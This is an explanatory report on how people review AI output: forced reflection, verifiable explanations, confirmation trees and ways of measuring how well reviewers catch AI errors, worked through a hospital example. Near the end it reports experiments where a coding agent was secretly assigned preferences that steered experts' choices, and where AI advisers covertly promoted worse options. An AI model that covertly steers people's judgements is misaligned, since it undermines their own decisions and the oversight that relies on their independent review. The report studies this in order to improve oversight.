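An AI could also voice an objection that somebody is afraid to make. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried this with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", who used a text chat to choose between candidates for a promotion or between contractors. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior a bold one. The seniors also decided whether the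 junior deserved a bonus.

Every group did one task without AI. In the other task, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In half of the groups, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, which the researchers expected to make juniors feel safer.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI argued by itself | AI also relayed the junior's views |
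|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt pushed aside | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were happier when the AI argued by itself, but felt less safe and more excluded when it relayed their own arguments. Interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Seeing the group ignore the AI's argument hurts a junior more when the argument is secretly their own. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's turn to speak, and some found it hard to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI.

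Each AI condition had only 12 juniors. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, also reports greater satisfaction with AI counterarguments. However, its scores for juniors match so closely that it appears to describe the same 12 groups, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI improved any decision. About 80% of the final decisions matched the seniors' preferences. A booking clerk who feels better about a decision gains something even without influencing it, but the hospital still doesn't benefit from what the clerk knows.

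### Running the discussion

These results support some steps a facilitator can take, but researchers have tested few of them directly with AI. The rest come from older research on groups or are inferred from what went wrong in the experiments.

| Move | Tested with AI in groups? |
|---|---|
| Everyone writes an answer in silence first | Not separately; some experiments required it of everyone |
| The AI's output comes after a first discussion | Yes, by Natali and colleagues, with no clear result |
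| The AI's output is labelled | Not separately |
| The most senior person speaks last | No; older research on groups |
| Someone argues against the AI's output | Yes, but only with an LLM in the role, and the gain was small |
| The AI never breaks a tie | No; inferred from the chat logs |

Workshop members write down their answers before the discussion because these are the only record of what they thought independently. In Solomon Asch's experiments, which Tsuchiya and Baba cite, people went along with an obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials when everyone else had given it. For the volunteer driver scheme, each member would write down how many missed appointments the scheme might prevent. The facilitator would then collect the cards and read out the numbers without names. Some people will still be identifiable from their reasons, such as a booking clerk who gives a reason that only the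 clerk could know.

People then explain their estimates, starting with the clerks and patients and ending with the doctors, the finance manager and, if present, the director. If the director begins by praising the idea of volunteer drivers, the clerk who knows why the last scheme collapsed may keep quiet. In Lee and colleagues' study, senior participants could speak whenever they liked, and they usually got their way even when an AI argued with them.

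The facilitator introduces the AI's score only after this, and says which parts came from the AI and which from people. Labelling the AI's parts may lead some members to dismiss good advice, but hiding the source would leave the group unable to ask what the score was based on. The facilitator should present the score rather than the director, because otherwise disagreeing with the AI may look like disagreeing with the boss. The group also needs at least as much time for discussion after seeing the score as before. Otherwise the first discussion may harden people's views, as Natali and colleagues suspect happened in their experiment.

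Next, somebody argues against the score. INTHEBLACK's *Getting devil's advocate roles right* passes on practitioners' advice to appoint at least two devil's advocates in a group of seven or more, so the hospital's group of 12 would need two. Nobody tested this advice with AI. According to earlier research cited by Chiang and colleagues, people argue less convincingly for views they do not hold, and they may worry about losing the group's acceptance. It therefore makes sense to choose people with real doubts where possible, and to rotate the role with each proposal so that nobody becomes the person who always objects.

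The devil's advocates will argue against many scores that are right, so, like anyone considering an override, they should look for a fact the AI lacked. Members then write a second estimate in private. If they still disagree, they can vote, run a small trial or postpone the decision. They should not use the AI's score as a tiebreaker, because they have already taken it into account and would be counting it twice.

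All this might take nine minutes per proposal, or six hours for all 40. The hospital could have members write their silent estimates for every proposal before the meeting, then fully discuss only the few where those estimates differ most from the AI's or where a change in score would affect which five get the money. Members should also discuss two or three proposals picked at random, because they and the AI may agree on a score that is wrong.

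## Choosing the form of the check

One way to review AI output is to write down an estimate before a discussion. The alternatives differ mainly in when people see the AI's answer and how much work it takes to agree with it.

| Arrangement | How it is supposed to help | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| See the AI's answer and approve it | People catch obvious errors | A few seconds per item |
| Answer first, then see the AI's answer | People have a view of their own to compare with it | The time to do the whole task, plus a second look |
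| Receive an explanation | People can find the flaw in the reasoning | Reading time |
| Wait, or give a reason | The interruption makes people think | A delay on every item, including those the AI got right |
| Keep the two judgements separate and compare them | The AI cannot influence anyone's judgement | The time to do the whole task, plus a second person when the two disagree |

Approving an answer on sight is the default because it takes so little effort. Many of the experiments above tested some version of it, and people missed a lot of errors.

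### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine. Doctors often make diagnostic errors through bias or by combining information badly, even when they have the knowledge they need. Some clinics therefore interrupted doctors as they made a decision, with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a demand to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that this improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias did.

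They tried the same idea on people using AI. The 199 online workers in their experiment looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave its reasons. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

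Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | One of the three forced steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

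The forced steps cut the rate at which people followed wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. However, people who had never seen a suggestion still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The forced steps must therefore have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than having to click a button.

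The evidence is mixed on whether people dislike cognitive forcing. The workers found the forced versions more complex, but they did not like or trust them significantly less. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, though this is a correlation and not an effect of the forced steps. Staff who faced 30-second waits all day might mind more than people doing a 15-minute study.

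The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking completed the whole task, including choosing the best replacement, 2% of the time without a forced step and 11% with one. For other people, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier job of picking the ingredient to replace.

Later results are no more encouraging. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but does not improve appropriate reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which AI recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forced steps did not reduce that bias.

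### Delays and required reasons

A delay gives people time to form a view but doesn't ensure that they do. Thirty seconds on each of the hospital's 600 comments would also add up to five hours of waiting.

There is less evidence for requiring a reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work as showing that people over-rely on AI less when they must consider why a suggestion might be wrong. But the study it cites appears to be the one by Buçinca and colleagues, and none of the three steps in that study required people to consider this.

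If people have to give a reason only when they overrule the AI, they will probably overrule it less, as with the compulsory corrections that Beck and colleagues tested. Where wrong approvals would do serious harm, people should therefore also have to write a one-sentence reason when they agree.

### Physicians with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether forming a view first would protect physicians from an AI that was breaking down. The researchers call all 48 participants in their trial physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

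Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but its recommendations were right for only nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and the others saw the AI's answer first.

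Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

Participants' first answers did not get significantly worse, and after the first block they would have done better to keep those answers. But their confidence in them fell before their trust in the AI did. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

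The result for the last block is hard to interpret because the AI's failure coincided with the mismatched pictures. It is also unusual for an AI to be wrong every time, and everyone saw the blocks in the same order. But answering first had no clear benefit in the earlier blocks either, where the AI failed more realistically.

### A first answer does not settle a disagreement

The most likely reason the two experiments had different results is that the AI's mistakes were easier to see in the meal experiment. There, the AI's list left out an ingredient that was visible on the plate, so anyone who looked carefully could find the mistake. The physicians could only compare the AI's "normal" or "abnormal" with what they had heard. They could tell from their first answer that they disagreed with the AI, but not which of them was right.

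It was reasonable for the physicians to defer, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. The two will disagree when only the AI is right (0.96 × 0.25 = 24% of cases) or when only the physician is right (0.04 × 0.75 = 3%). So the physician should expect the AI to be right in 24 out of every 27 disagreements, or 89%.

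However, that physician should also expect to disagree with the AI on only about 27% of recordings. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the figure would have been 75%. One disagreement is weak evidence against an AI with a good record, but disagreement on seven or eight recordings in ten is strong evidence that it has broken down. People are unlikely to count their disagreements while they concentrate on heart sounds. Software can count for them, but only if it has their first answers. This may be a better reason to collect first answers than any effect on the person giving them.

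Answering first can also make people too stubborn. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may anchor on their initial guess. Whether people rely on the AI too much or too little probably depends on their confidence. In a study of visual puzzles described below, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Sticking with an answer out of confidence helps only if people feel surer when they are right, but the physicians lost confidence without becoming less accurate.

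At the hospital, a first answer is therefore most useful to a booking clerk who can support it with evidence, such as the date the bus stopped running. A finance manager with only a rough idea of how many patients would use volunteer drivers may write down a number and then abandon it or cling to it without good reason.

### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation could supply those grounds. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let a person verify the answer. For example, finding the way through a large maze can take a long time, but checking a path that somebody has drawn is easy. A list of the factors that mattered most to a prediction is less useful, because the list can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong.

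Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five tests where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score seemed to be enough without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tests themselves after the results were public.

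Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five studies with 731 people. Participants chose the true exit from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path highlighted. Highlighting the path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium mazes, but they accepted fewer in the largest mazes.

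Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. People check when checking takes much less effort than doing the task themselves, and otherwise they may accept the answer. Explanations helped less when they were harder to follow, as with a path written as "left, up, right, up". Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, which fits what Shaw and Nave found with payment and feedback.

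But the researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a path that went through a wall. An LLM's explanation of a wrong answer rarely contains such an obvious error.

An explanation can still help if people have the material to check it against. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles with written logic problems. In one study of visual puzzles, 27 people were right 37% of the time alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer, and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy.

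The logic problems gave the opposite result. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw an LLM's explanation were right 72.5% of the time, well above the AI's own 60%. People with the explanation corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large. The explanations probably helped because the question contains everything needed to check a logical argument, so a reader can compare the two line by line. Fok and Weld had classed the explanations in an earlier logical reasoning experiment as not allowing verification, which suggests that it is hard to tell in advance which explanations people will be able to check.

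### Explanations that mainly persuade

An explanation that people cannot check may only make them agree with the AI more often. If the AI is usually right, this raises accuracy even though people have become no better at spotting its errors. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore recommend measuring overall accuracy and, separately, how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

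Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured this by giving high-school graduates mathematics and science problems that they could not solve themselves, taken from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from an LLM, and half of these answers were right. The second column of figures is calculated from the accuracy rates they report.

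| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the arguments on both sides stood out for reducing their acceptance of wrong answers, but with 25 people per version, the difference from showing nothing was only about six answers in a hundred. Their conclusion that only this version really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones is too strong, because people who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall. Showing both sides is still a low-effort precaution where people have only their own judgement to go on, as the screeners at MIT Solve did with subjective criteria.

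Another compromise is to show only part of an explanation, to get people to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions in tests of finding shortest paths and correcting short texts. *AI Watchdog*, however, reports that partial solutions helped less than complete ones.

Evidence is often more useful than an explanation for checking an AI's answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong ones. In a fact-checking study reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% always opened both. Some used the passages to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.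 The explanations did not increase over-reliance in this study, perhaps because the evidence was one click away.

The hospital should therefore show the attendance records next to a forecast about text reminders, rather than a paragraph on why reminders work. It has no such records for volunteer drivers, and a better-written explanation will not make up for the missing records.

### Separate judgements with a tie-breaker

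Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, object to using AI as an adviser at all, because advice is useful only if people can tell good from bad, and they are poor at this. They propose instead that one person and the AI judge each case separately. If the two agree, their judgement becomes the decision, and if they disagree, a second person judges the case and decides. People then need to be good at the task but not at judging advice.

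Berger and colleagues compared this method, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, with AI advice in ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI's advice came with explanations, the tree still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all of them on fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

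The researchers tested the tree by recombining answers that people had given without AI, so nobody used it to make these decisions. A real tie-breaker who knows that a colleague has disagreed with the AI may think differently, so it is best not to tell them who gave which answer.

The tree's advantage also comes with a serious drawback, which shows up when the AI and the first person disagree.

| When the AI disagreed with the first person | Person with AI advice ended up right | Tie-breaker was right |
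|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People with advice mostly kept their first answer, which made them less accurate when the AI was right but protected them when it was wrong. The tie-breaker had no first answer to keep. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the tree was more accurate on average. But when the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. It is therefore a poor choice if the check is mainly meant to catch rare AI errors that do serious harm.

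### A worked example

Take again the question of which of the hospital's 40 proposals would prevent at least 50 missed appointments a year. Suppose that the AI is right 80% of the time and each person 75%, and that their errors are independent. The tree reaches the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right: 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 11.25%.
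- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right: 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 15%.

These add up to 86.25%, better than either the AI or one person alone. The first person and the AI disagree in 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 35% of cases, so a second person has to judge 14 of the 40 proposals, making 54 human judgements in total. A majority vote of three people, with the third voting only when the other two disagree, would take 95 judgements on average and be right 84.4% of the time.

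For comparison, suppose one person answers first, then sees the AI's advice and responds to it as people did on average in the ten datasets. Their final accuracy would be 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.34, or about 79%, slightly lower than the AI's alone.

Shared errors reduce the tree's gain. Suppose some proposals fool the AI and everyone else, perhaps because they worked well in a published trial at a very different hospital. Overall, the AI is still at 80% and each person at 75%, and their errors on the other proposals are independent.

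| Proposals that fool everyone | Second person needed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 86.25% |
| 10% | 22% | 84.7% |
| 15% | 14% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 5% | 79.7% |

When the AI and the first person make the same mistake, they agree, so nobody checks the case again. In the last row of the table, the first person shares every AI error, so the second person can never correct the AI and occasionally overrules it when it is right. A low rate of disagreement is not reassuring, since in this table it goes with lower accuracy.

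Errors were shared in practice too. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), tested the method on six datasets. In all six, the method was more accurate than a majority of three people, by 2 to 10 points, but less accurate than the AI alone. It needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the majority did. An organisation that cared only about average accuracy would have used the AI alone. The case for the tree is that at least one person has independently reached every decision and can answer for it.

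The hospital would find it hard to keep errors independent once everyone has seen the same nine AI themes. The first judge and the tie-breaker should ideally come from different clinics and read the proposals before seeing any AI output.

The hospital can also use the tree to guard against one kind of error more than the other. If dropping a good proposal is much worse than funding a useless one, the hospital can set the AI to recommend every proposal that has a reasonable chance of working. The hospital then drops a recommended proposal only if two people independently reject it.

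### Matching the check to the task

None of these experiments compared all five arrangements on the same task, so any advice on choosing between them involves some guesswork. Higher stakes justify more effort on a check, but people can put less effort into each one when there are many answers to check. The most important factor is probably whether someone can verify the AI's answer quickly, because that determines whether they learn anything from looking at it.

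| Stakes | Volume | Can someone verify the answer quickly? | Form of check | In the hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Yes | See the AI's answer and approve it, for a random sample | Whether a comment is under the right theme |
| Low | Any | No | Use the AI's answer, and change it if problems appear | Which proposals to discuss first |
| High | High | Yes | Read everything the AI flags, and a random sample of the rest without seeing its answers | Which of the 600 comments report harm to a patient |
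| High | Low | Yes | See the AI's answer with its evidence, and look the evidence up | Whether a quotation supports an arrow on the causal map |
| High | Medium | No, but there is a right answer | Keep the judgements separate, with a tie-breaker | Which of the 40 proposals would prevent 50 missed appointments |
| High | Low | No, but there is a right answer | Several people answer first, then read arguments for and against | The few proposals closest to the funding line |
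| High | Any | No, because it is a question of values | People record their decision before they see the AI's view | Whether overbooking is fair |

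## Measuring whether the checking works

Two reviewers can overrule an AI equally often and still differ widely in how well they check it. Suppose the hospital's AI decides whether each of 200 patient comments is a complaint about the appointment letter, and gets 30 wrong. Two booking clerks, Asha and Tom, each review all 200 answers and overturn 20.

| | Asha | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
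| Wrong answers overturned, out of 30 | 18 | 4 |
| Right answers overturned, out of 170 | 2 | 16 |
| Share of wrong advice rejected | 60% | 13% |
| Share of right advice kept | 99% | 91% |
| Final accuracy | 93% | 79% |

The AI alone was right 85% of the time, so Asha's overrides raised accuracy and Tom's lowered it. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell them apart.

The share of wrong advice rejected is the fraction of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer overturned (18/30 for Asha). The share of right advice kept is the fraction of its right answers that the reviewer left alone (168/170). An organisation needs both figures, because a reviewer can score 100% on the first by overturning everything or on the second by approving everything. Weighting them by the AI's shares of wrong and right answers gives the final accuracy, which for Asha is 0.85 × 0.988 + 0.15 × 0.60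 = 0.93.

### Measures from research

Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula for how accurate a reviewer would be if they could not tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is right a share *A* of the time and the reviewer accepts a share *h* of its answers at random, the expected accuracy is *hA* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *A*). For someone who accepts 90% of the answers in the example, that is 78%. Tom got 79%, or two more comments right than the formula predicts, but random overrides would do at least that well about one time in three.

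Schoeffer and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment in which an AI was right about 67% of the time. People shown one kind of explanation followed the AI's recommendations 86% of the time and were right 61.5% of the time. If they had overridden the AI equally often but at random, they would have been right 62.5% of the time.

They also propose a score for the quality of reliance. A reviewer who overturns 20 of these 200 answers will be 75% accurate if all 20 were right and 95% accurate if all 20 were wrong. The score is the reviewer's position between those two limits, from 0 to 1, so Asha gets 0.9 and Tom 0.2. It should not be used alone, because a clerk who overturned one wrong answer and approved the other 199 would get a perfect score while letting 29 errors through.

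Final accuracy can also improve without people catching more of the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points because people accepted more of the right advice. They overruled 40% of the wrong advice without explanations and 38% with them.

Another pair of measures, by Schemmer and colleagues, requires people to record a first answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain that the older measures cannot separate good judgement from simple overlap, where the person and the AI would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases where the two disagreed at first and one of them was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes the measures as fractions,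 which in plain words are:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person did not switch.

The second measure, relative self-reliance, can show why Asha missed 12 of the 30 errors. If her first answer was right on 18 and she kept all 18, her relative self-reliance is 100%, and she missed the other 12 because she did not recognise them. More training about appointment letters might then help. If her first answer was right on all 30 and she gave up 12 of those answers, her relative self-reliance is 60%. In that case she knew enough but the AI changed her mind, so it would be better to keep her judgement separate from the AI's.

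The hospital will find little to compare its results with. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

### Planting errors

All of these measures require knowing which answers were wrong. Someone outside the review can plant errors by changing 20 of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, then count how many the reviewer catches.

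Suppose the reviewer catches 12 of the 20, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from 36% to 81%. A reviewer with a true rate of 36% would catch 12 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 81% would catch 12 or fewer about as often.

| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
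| 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors this quarter and 15 of 20 the next, the hospital has no good evidence of improvement. Twenty planted errors are enough to show that a check has stopped working, but too few to rank clerks or detect a gradual decline.

The kinds of error used in a test matter as much as the number. The workers Beck and colleagues studied caught wrong digits far more often than errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules, so a tester could get almost any catch rate by changing the mix. It is better to report the catch rate for each type separately. The most realistic errors are ones that the same AI made in the past and somebody later found.

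The test should include some scores that are too low and some that are too high, like the harsh and generous marks that Goulas and colleagues showed to teachers. For forecasts, the tester should record how far each corrected forecast is from the right one, because a reviewer may notice that a forecast is too high but lower it by only half as much as needed.

Omission errors need a different test. The tester could take the AI's list of themes from an earlier project, delete an important one, and see whether anyone reading the comments points out that it is missing.

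Planting errors will probably make the reviewer seem better at catching mistakes than they are in ordinary work. If the AI has misplaced 12 of the 600 comments and the tester adds 20 errors, the reviewer meets a mistake roughly every 19 comments instead of every 50, and frequent errors help people stay alert. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also overturn more correct answers, so the tester should count those mistakes too.

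### Keeping planted errors out of real decisions

Planting errors deceives reviewers and takes up time they thought they were spending on useful work. The hospital should tell them beforehand that some items will contain deliberate errors, without saying which, and show them the answers soon afterwards. It should also agree with staff how the results will be used. A score of 12 out of 20 is too imprecise to justify disciplining someone, because its confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. If managers use it that way, the other reviewers will start looking for planted errors instead of reading the comments.

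The larger risk is that a planted error gets into real use. The safest material is a past round of comments that the hospital has already dealt with, or a copy of the current round that isn't used for anything else. If the test has to run on live work, somebody other than the reviewer keeps a list of the planted items, restores the right answers before anyone uses the output, and confirms that all 20 are back. They then rerun any totals or summaries that the AI produced from the altered version. The tester should not hide a real report of harm to a patient, even briefly.

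Correcting a planted number does not undo its effect on people who have already seen it. If workshop participants discuss a planted forecast of 200 prevented appointments and then learn that the real one is 90, their estimates may stay too high. Planted scores should therefore be used only in a rehearsal with old proposals, never in the workshop that chooses the five proposals.

### Judging a random sample again

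In blind re-judging, a second person judges a random sample of the reviewed items without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's decision. A third person settles any disagreements. This takes more work than planting errors, but it finds the AI's real mistakes without deceiving anyone.

Suppose the facilitator has reviewed all 600 comments and corrected 18 that the AI had misplaced. A nurse re-judges 100 of the 600, and after the disagreements are settled, 6 are still in the wrong pile. At that rate, about 36 errors remain in the full set, so the facilitator caught 18 of about 54, or a third. The interval is again wide, because 6 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of 2% to 13%, which puts the catch rate between 19% and 57%. Even so, the hospital now knows that the review probably missed a lot, which nobody could have learned from the log.

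The second judgement can also be wrong. People who know a subject often disagree about themes, and their own ratings drift over time. Mixing in 20 items that the nurse has judged before helps to check for this. If the nurse contradicts their earlier answer on 3 of the 20, some of the apparent errors in the sample are due to the nurse's inconsistency.

A similar design can measure the AI's influence on a single person. That person judges the same items once alone and once with AI, as the pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues did. Some people would also need to judge the items twice without AI, to show how much of the change is ordinary inconsistency.

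### Review times and outcomes

Review times are easy to collect, since most software already records them. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 120-word comment takes about 30 seconds to read, and someone who approved it in 4 seconds did not read it.

A long time spent on a comment is much weaker evidence, because the person may have left it open while making tea. Plotting time against comment length is more useful. Someone who reads the comments will take longer over the long ones, while someone who clicks through at a steady pace will spend about 6 seconds on each, whether it has 15 words or 300. The test stops working once managers set a minimum time, because people will wait until it has passed.

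Comparing decisions with outcomes is in principle the best test, but it is also the slowest. The hospital will eventually learn what its five funded proposals achieved, but five results are too few to distinguish skill from luck. If people had overruled the AI on all five and were right about four, someone tossing a coin would do at least as well 19% of the time. The hospital would learn faster from smaller forecasts. If the AI predicts missed appointments for ten clinics every month and managers may adjust its figures, the hospital will have 120 results within a year. Those results would show how well managers adjust attendance forecasts, though that skill may not carry over to decisions about volunteer drivers.

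### Written reasons as evidence

Many organisations treat a written reason as proof that a person made the decision. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this for the AI company Anthropic in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect, to analyse data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The analysis was for a fictional farming cooperative deciding whether to extend or end an advisory programme for its members.

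The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent was instructed to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

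Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, but half of their choices would have matched it by chance. Switching the agent's preference to a given option raised the probability that participants chose it by 72 percentage points, which is a clearer measure of the effect.

When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, although they remembered most of their decisions accurately.

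None of this shows that they decided badly. Both options were reasonable, and a good argument is still good when it comes from a machine. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains that such choices depend on the experience and values of the person making them. People asked to justify a choice may also repeat an argument without thinking to mention where they heard it, so the 15% figure does not prove that the others were unaware of the influence.

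The agent may have improved the work in other ways. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. All 50 participants had the agent, so the unaided analyses must have come from other people, who may have been less skilled.

The results also call for caution because, according to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, and the participants were new to farming. The coin flip had no statistically significant direct effect on the final recommendation. However, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent also argued for its side more deliberately than an ordinary assistant would. But when the researchers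 ran it with no assigned preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary assistant could push every team that uses it in the same direction.

Experience may not make the reasons people give for their judgements more reliable. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had altered. The prices influenced the agents as strongly as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and most of the agents denied it.

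Asking people how much they relied on the AI gives a little more information. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied on the system agreed with it more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in agreement. Satisfaction is probably a worse guide. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people, in which some AI advisers secretly promoted the worse options in everyday decisions. With these advisers, people's odds of preferring a worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet 76% to 87% of people called the advisers helpful.

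A written reason is still useful to the hospital because it gives a case for the decision that others can dispute. But to show that a person made that case, the hospital needs a record dated before the AI's output appeared, such as the card on which a workshop member wrote a first estimate.

### When no answer is correct

Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the standard measures of reliance assume there is a correct answer. For a question such as whether overbooking is fair, the hospital can instead measure how far people's views moved towards the AI's.

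Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the person did not move, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's answer. If a nurse first rates overbooking 3 out of 10 for fairness, then changes the rating to 5 after seeing the AI's 7, the weight is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. A negative weight means that the person moved away from the AI's answer. The formula fails when the first answer equals the AI's and becomes erratic when the two are close, so those cases are best left out. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average weight of about 0.3 for advice in general.

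People also change each other's minds. To separate this from the AI's influence, the facilitator can get the AI's view on ten questions of value and show the group only five of those views, chosen at random. If members move by 0.4 towards the views they saw and by 0.1 towards those they did not see, the AI's own influence is about 0.3, though ten questions give only a rough figure.

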